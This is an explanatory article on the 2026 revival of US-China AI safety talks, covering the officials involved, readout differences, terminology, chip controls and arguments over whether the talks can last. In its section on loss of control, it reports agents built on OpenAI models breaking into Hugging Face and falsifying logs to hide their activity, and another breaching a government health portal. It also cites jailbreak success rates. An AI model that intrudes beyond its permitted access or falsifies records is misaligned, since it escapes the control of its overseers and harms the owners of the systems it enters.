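# US-China dialogue on AI safety, and how closely China follows Western AI safety work

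## Who talks to whom, and what each side means by AI safety

US-China dialogue on AI safety covers the official and unofficial talks in which the two countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to limit them. The talks mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, most of which are built by American and Chinese companies. The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, then let them lapse for two years. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping revived them in 2026. The two presidents met three times between May and November, set up a formal dialogue, and agreed to open an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Over the same months, the US government tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent.

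### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, called Track 1, representatives speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 talks are between scholars, scientists and former officials, who have no such authority and so can explore ideas that a serving official could not voice. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI since 2019.

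People outside official channels often press for official talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official (Track 1) talks on AI to resume. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published after the May summit, recounts both appeals.

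After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Differences between the two are often the best evidence of what the sides did not settle. The accounts of the September 2026 summit in Washington differ slightly. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The White House published its fact sheet as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that fact sheet lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", and says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI. The Chinese list doesn't include that agreement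 and still uses "AI".

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general because, as Trump put it, "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In other writing, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, which nobody has yet built. An "SI incident" in an American document can therefore mean an accident with an ordinary software agent.

Readouts have differed on weightier matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that after the May summit in Beijing, the White House named rare earths, metals whose export China restricts, as a concern, while China's main diplomatic readout did not mention them. Some agreements appear in neither readout. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that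 use AI. No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. A point found in both readouts deserves more trust than one based on a television interview.

### The bodies on each side

The Treasury leads on the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the chief US official for relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and he conducted the September talks in New York alongside Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The president and the National Security Council, his staff for foreign and defence policy, set the US position. The State Department handles wider diplomacy, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the Shenzhen meeting in November.

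The US Commerce Department issues the export controls that limit which chips may go to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department dropped "safety" from the name.

These roles overlap awkwardly, because the department that leads the AI dialogue also helped write the restrictions that China most resents. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that Commerce issued on 16 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the State Department also helped draft it. The negotiators have tried to keep the two subjects separate. Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda when the sides discussed AI, according to The Business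 Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry share the diplomatic work. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on relations with Washington, and on 19 May its spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan for AI talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The talks then went to the trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads for China, with the trade negotiator Li Chenggang under him. In September, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks outside that mechanism in Geneva in 2024, when the White House and the State Department met a delegation from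 the Foreign Ministry.

Other bodies write China's rules for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which answers to both the Communist Party and the state, is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. Companies must file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turns broad policy into technical requirements and issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies.

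State-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence do most of China's research on dangerous capabilities. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The think tanks involved are CISS at Tsinghua, a center for AI governance at Fudan University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Their scholars do not state official policy, but they help shape the domestic debate.

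In both countries, finance and trade officials lead the dialogue, while other agencies handle the technical issues. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who might come from existing safety institutions or new regulators.

The two militaries hold their own talks. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai later that month under an older agreement on encounters at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

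### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers in the field usually distinguish "AI safety", which concerns accidents and unintended behaviour, from "AI security", which concerns attackers and national defence. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which in official use also covers the political security of the party-state. Translators have to choose one English word or print both.

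A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025, applies the word "safety" to a wide range of problems. Developers must guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. It then covers discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of privacy and other personal rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where a mistake could do serious harm, such as medical information. Developers use the same procedure for all of these risks. They filter the training data, compile at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least once a month, and check whether the model's answers are "safe".

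Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, looked at what the standard means in practice. One set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek gave stock statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programs. Alibaba's model named some programs and praised official efforts.

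The test covered only three chatbots and one question, but the standard itself is clear. When a Chinese company reports passing an *anquan* test, a foreign reader needs to know which risks the test covered before concluding much about accidents or weapons. TC260's framework covers more of the technical hazards that worry Western researchers, including the loss of human control over AI. Like the standard, it deals with them alongside the control of information.

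The American terms are also political. In September, Bessent described the proposed notification mechanism as one for national security incidents, and Washington also justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that "AI security" should not become a pretext for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. Chinese critics thus suspect that the United States uses the term to hide an effort to hold China back, much as Western critics suspect that China uses its own term to hide censorship.

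### The risks under discussion

After the New York talks, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main AI risks, whether from runaway agents or non-state actors, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong financial news report. Military use is a third risk.

Misuse by non-state actors means criminals, terrorists or other small groups using AI to do what once took a state's resources. The usual examples are hacking and biological weapons. A text from Tsinghua CISS mentions the worry that individuals could gain capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories.

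Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Small-scale cases have already occurred. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing a Reuters report. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal.

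Military escalation is the risk that AI helps start or widen a conflict, either because commanders under time pressure come to rely on machine recommendations or because one side mistakes an AI-driven event for an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who favours clear limits on military AI, concedes that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger a war are still lacking.

The categories overlap in practice. Xiao Qian of CISS has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the same problem in November, referring to the OpenAI breaches. It is unclear, he said, how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the passage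 and adds mass surveillance as a possible flashpoint. Some Chinese lists of AI risks are longer. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, includes deepfakes and the effects of AI on employment.

### How far apart the two countries are

The United States leads China in both models and computing power, and its lead in computing power looks much larger. Trump told reporters on 26 September 2026 that the country was ahead on models "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no measurement and was explaining why he would not open American technology to China, so the figure is best read as a political claim. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also sees an American advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch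 up.

The Business Times says Chinese products are fast narrowing the gap. US officials and AI companies attribute part of that progress to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". He said Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they built up that industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The H200, a second-tier product, is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence.

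China has made up part of the shortfall abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The forecast predates the November chip rule, which restricts remote rental. The rule's effect will depend on how strictly the US enforces it.

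### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: President Joe Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first intergovernmental talks on AI.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 30 October 2025, Busan: Trump and Xi meet for the first time in Trump's second term.
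- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and He Lifeng hold AI talks ahead of the leaders' summit.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Xi makes a state visit, and the leaders agree on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.
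- 27 November 2026: the date set for the next AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.
- December 2026, Miami: Trump and Xi expect to meet at the Group of 20 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Two questions

Such talks may not last. The first attempt stopped after one round, and the second depends heavily on two leaders and on a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027.

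The other question is whether Western conduct shapes Chinese choices, with or without talks. Chinese companies and regulators can read what American labs publish, see which safeguards those labs adopt, and study Western laws. Some observers think Chinese companies and regulators do this closely and act on what they find. Policy following means adopting a rule, commitment or practice because it was observed abroad, which is hard to distinguish from China reaching the same rule for its own reasons.

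The importance of the talks depends partly on how closely China follows Western AI safety policy. If it follows closely, a breakdown in the talks would do less harm, because what American companies and regulators do at home would still influence Chinese practice, for better or worse. If it does not, more depends on negotiation. Some tasks require contact in either case. A government can copy a testing method from a published paper, but it cannot learn from one whether an intrusion into its power grid an hour ago was an accident.

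## The case that narrow talks can last

People who expect the revived talks to last argue that some AI risks would harm both countries, whoever causes them, and that each country can reduce its exposure only if the other acts too. They also argue that talks limited to those risks don't weaken either side's competitive position, so both governments have a reason to keep talking even when relations are bad.

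Few people on either side dispute that AI poses risks to both countries. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the May summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that terrorists or criminals could use AI against either country. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the Chinese think tank CICIR argued in the same week that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, and that only China and the United States could lead other countries toward an effective framework.

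Chan calls the second step "safety arbitrage". An attacker refused by one country's models can turn to the least restrictive model in the other, so strict rules at home give only partial protection. In US government tests, standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety controls) drew harmful answers from a 2025 DeepSeek model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer available through QOSHE, cites these figures.

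China is exposed to American decisions too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and set up a program to help organizations harden their systems. The program has since expanded to 150 organizations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none of them is Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

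Open-weight models weaken the second step. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and users can alter them without the developer's knowledge. An agreement on safeguards could shape the next release, but neither government could recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The case that narrow talks can last doesn't assume that the two countries trust each other. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, credits the dialogue's seven years to mutual interest. That is encouraging but limited evidence, since governments have less reason to break off unofficial talks, which commit them to nothing. Ryan Hass, also of Brookings, adds that progress has been uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved quickly. If official talks go the same way, one unproductive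 round won't mean they have failed.

### Three Chinese proposals

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, calls sweeping frameworks unrealistic for now. Xiao would begin instead with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, work on shared terminology, and exercises in which the two sides rehearse a system failure that one of them might misread.

By September, Xiao had a fuller agenda. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. Xiao sees the clearest opening in misuse, where the two governments could name categories of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. On malfunctions, a joint technical group could meet regularly. The social effects,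 such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive. For emergencies, Xiao would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies, because government has the authority to act, even though most of the expertise is in companies and universities.

Xiao's account of the obstacles also changed. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published in May, Xiao (2026) asked Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival in AI. In the September article, Xiao also faults Beijing for publishing no clear agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the topics, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington soon ignored that advice and issued its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the presidents still met. One meeting proves little, but it suggests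 that contact between the leaders can survive more friction than Xiao feared.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at CISS, proposes building on the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Russia could adopt the same principle, and China and the United States could extend it to other strategic weapons systems. The two countries could also go through nuclear command systems step by step to identify where AI adds risk and agree on red lines. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic.

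The leaders may since have gone beyond what Sun proposed. According to The Straits Times, the unwritten agreement on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen covers any "major military operation". That would include much more than nuclear weapons, depending on what counts as "major".

Sun hopes that a focus on risk will lead the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. But Sun's agenda also includes climate forecasting, farming and public health. Those subjects might generate goodwill, but they would also take the talks far from the narrow agenda that is supposed to protect them. Sun is more cautious about military matters, and advises against rushing into substantive dialogue or technical cooperation while the two sides lack trust and ways to verify promises.

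Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most explicit about what China would refuse. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) asks that cooperation be reciprocal, bounded and open. Reciprocity means exchanging views on incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Cai writes that China could support compatible test formats and shared vocabulary, but could not accept American test results as an international standard or "intrusive audits" of model weights and training data. Bounded cooperation would limit the talks to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Openness means letting developing countries help make the rules.

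Cai's conditions would make talks easier for Beijing to accept. They also rule out the inspections that a binding agreement on model development would probably need, so each government would learn only what the other chose to disclose.

### The American versions

Chan suggests three measures: nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. The information could include suspicious prompts, patterns of behavior and the likely aims of those responsible. At a Brookings event in October, Chan called this exchange "selective sharing" and said it could begin with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

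The Straits Times reported that Chan has also said Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If so, the talks depend partly on a lead that may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, covers the military side in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of both delegations to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. She starts from the rapid advance of military platforms that use AI.

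Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want the official dialogue to avoid negotiation. Technical experts would meet often to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, because neither country's restraint depended on the other's. They would exclude chip controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks, and would not use the talks to press China to abandon open models.

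Talks of this kind are hard to break because they contain no bargain on which either side could cheat, but they are also easier to abandon. If each country would take the same precautions anyway, the dialogue only helps it learn faster, so it loses less by ending it. Under Chan's guidelines, each side has more at stake because the protection depends on what the other does, but each also has more to accuse the other of neglecting.

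US and Chinese interests may be closest on loss of control, since neither government wants a system it cannot stop. Three American researchers, one from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April making that case. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a warning method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signals of loss of control before it becomes a crisis. The three came home convinced that a basis for structured dialogue exists, but they had gone to argue for one, so their impression needs support from officials' actions.

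### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former US officials argue that the talks are worthwhile because Washington learns from them, even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event in July that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Chu asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

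This gives Washington a reason to attend even when a round produces nothing, and China can expect to learn about American systems in return. But this motive conflicts with the rest of the case. A Chinese official who reads Chu's remark has good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements and keep the engineers at home. If both sides attend mainly to collect information, the meetings could continue for years while neither says anything useful about its own failures.

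### Cold War precedents

Advocates of narrow talks often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed shared dangers under worse conditions. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, looked to the past for ways to reduce AI risk, and Xiao cites Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements. These precedents support the case only to the extent that the conditions that sustained them also hold for AI.

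During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link. Operators tested it constantly, and the leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline was inexpensive and required neither government to reveal secrets or limit its arsenal. Both governments also feared a nuclear war that neither had intended.

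An AI line could be just as cheap and undemanding. The shared fear is less certain, but Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, see signs of it. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and alarm over Mythos appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach. Elmgren and Koh think that if both sides are about equally concerned, that is the best protection against either one demanding concessions in return for taking part.

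The two countries have had hotlines for decades, but their record is poor. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to respond. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the Soviet experience may have led US officials to expect quick replies, but Beijing evidently did not share that expectation. The newer defense telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during the crises over Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023.

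The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and banned mock attacks on passing ships. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet, and it stayed in force after détente collapsed following the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

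It lasted partly because encounters at sea were frequent, the crews could usually see who had done what, and the officers at the annual review understood each other's work. AI incidents are harder to see and trace. The people who understand them best mostly work for companies, and trade negotiators lead the official dialogue.

A closer parallel is the 1998 maritime agreement between the US and Chinese militaries, under which officers met in Shanghai in November. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as a model for a standing AI dialogue. They conclude that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime meetings have lasted in the sense that both sides returned to them after a break. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they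 resumed only in 2024.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies two conditions that made this possible. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons. The first condition holds for some AI safeguards, but the second is in doubt because many safety techniques are part of the model itself and cannot be handed over separately.

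Washington and Moscow also controlled their own missiles and warships. Private companies build most advanced AI, so neither Washington nor Beijing can promise much about a frontier model without its developer's help.

### Separating safety from capability

The doubt about the locks applies to the whole argument. Its third step is that neither side loses its competitive position by talking about shared risks. This assumes that safety work can be kept apart from capability work. Xiao wants to separate the two but admits that this "is not easy".

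The strongest evidence against the assumption is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique from AI safety research that trains a model toward answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human wishes, and it also made them far more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of safety work that raises performance. A country that shares such a technique may strengthen its rival's products. Joint work can also expose secrets, since anyone estimating how AI could damage a power grid needs to know the grid's weak points. A dishonest partner could plant a hidden flaw in software that both countries use. The country in the lead has the most to lose from these risks and would have reason to withdraw.

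The reply is that these dangers vary greatly with the subject. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation and judged two of them less risky: shared protocols and research on verification. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. A rival learns almost nothing about building a better model from a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about whom to notify. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and it needn't reveal anything else. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Still, inspectors in a data center might learn about its hardware or security. The paper rates shared infrastructure and evaluations as riskier but doesn't advise against all cooperation on them.

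Within each subject, Knight and Singer separate what the two countries could discuss from what they should withhold. The countries could discuss how to organize a red team while keeping its specific tactics and findings to themselves. They could compare filters that sit outside a model and block dangerous requests, but should leave out any method that requires access to the model's inner workings. Even general advice on testing could leak some capability, but far less than joint research would.

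The reply is persuasive for notification rules, shared definitions and general testing practice, where the loss to the leading country looks small. It is much less persuasive for research on making advanced models controllable, which may require the access that both governments want to deny. That research matters most for preventing loss of control, which Kelly and colleagues went to China to discuss, so the talks most likely to last may contribute least to solving that problem.

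## The case that rivalry will empty or end the talks

Sceptics can accept that some AI risks threaten both countries and still expect little from the talks. They think both governments care more about leading in AI than about any shared danger. They make three separate predictions: that one government will break off the talks when relations sour, that the talks will continue but decide nothing, and that one side will use them to gain time, information or relief from export controls.

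These predictions are hard to reconcile. A government that benefits from the talks has little reason to leave them, and talks that decide nothing require so little of either side that they could survive most disputes, so evidence against one prediction may support another.

### Breaking off the talks

Beijing has often suspended dialogues over unrelated events. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it stopped talks on climate change, law enforcement and military matters, as the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Climate change harms both countries whoever causes it, so the suspension of those talks is a reason to doubt that shared risks will protect a dialogue.

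Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI dialogue, because the same officials handle both. On 30 November 2026, the US government warned American companies that business conditions in China had deteriorated significantly. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing" the next day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Miami later in December.

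Washington can also end talks. Julian Gewirtz, a China adviser in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior officials in Trump's second administration at first mocked AI safety and did not want to discuss it with China.

Kimmel also cites the Belgrade bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision. None of these crises began with an export control, so they are a better guide to how a clash over Taiwan would affect the AI talks than to how a new chip rule would.

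### Talks that decide nothing

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China still believes it can catch up in AI. That gives China little interest in limits that would preserve the US lead, and the United States has little interest in giving up that lead by agreeing to limits.

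Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view just before the summit. In *AI Safety*, a set of short comments by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best. Allison argued that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. The summit produced roughly the best outcome Allison had expected.

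An AI agreement would also be hard to verify. Inspectors under the naval treaties of the 1920s could measure a warship's tonnage. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. The institute, a free-market think tank, therefore advises Washington to hold talks but not sign any agreement.

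The two countries have already made an agreement that neither could verify. In 2015 they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither trusted the other to judge it. Elly Rostoum, one of Allison's colleagues, says that if the deal ever had any teeth, they are "pretty much gone now".

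Kimmel also polled two groups of experts: Americans who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and people now active in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance that official talks could make progress. They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former negotiators thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The negotiators' pessimism deserves weight because they had dealt with Chinese officials on other subjects, although most of that experience predates the current alarm about AI.

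Governments may also want talks for reasons other than results. Kimmel notes that a dialogue gives leaders something to announce after a quarrelsome summit, lets them look responsible, and can delay binding rules. The choice of delegates is one sign of such motives. The R Street Institute says that China sent Foreign Ministry officials without technical backgrounds to the earlier talks, which greatly limited the discussion, and that the Trump administration seems to be doing much the same.

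Even an agreed channel could go unused. In the Trivium China podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer discusses what Beijing would do after a major AI security incident. China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would stop communicating rather than share what had happened.

McGuire allows that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees those risks and what it can do at home. Talks with that purpose can succeed even if the two sides decide nothing, but they cannot make either country give up something it wants, which is the sceptics' main point.

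### Using the talks to gain an advantage

Seth Center led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks. In the WVIA interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center says the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Center suspects Beijing may see another opening now. American companies are warning that their own systems may be unsafe, and Chinese companies can keep selling their models around the world while the United States argues over whether to slow down.

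James Lewis, writing alongside Allison, says Xi wants to extract concessions from Trump while giving up as little as possible. American officials worry about two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks. Washington came to believe that it had accepted terms in both that hurt American companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). On this view, China wins easier terms by pleading that it is behind.

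Before the May summit, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* similarly argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

People who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The delegation may have been seeking an advantage, but one that feared a trap would have behaved in much the same way. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Center also thinks that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously and China's leaders have spoken about them a little more openly.

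Chinese sceptics accuse Washington of the same thing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that Washington could use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed the Trump administration had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the AI race.

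Bessent gives the opposite account. In May he said the two countries could have such discussions "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He also said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and then spread them to the world. Three researchers at Fudan University, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), took this as a sign of a larger ambition to set global norms.

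The best evidence that China has gained something is a delay in tighter US chip controls. Bessent pressed for the controls for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who opposed commercial warfare slowed the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Chinese companies meanwhile kept their indirect access to American chips. However, the newspaper attributes the delay to the wider thaw, of which the AI talks were only a part, and the delay ended in November.

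### Chips and rented computing power

Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. It has since loosened the rules for some chips and tightened them for others. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

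Few sales followed. The Fudan researchers say the testing requirement raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access, and that Beijing could see the payments as American profit from China's own computing infrastructure. Bessent says sales were low because China wants to build its own chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China amid growing scrutiny in Washington, although Bessent expected no change in the policy that permits the sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

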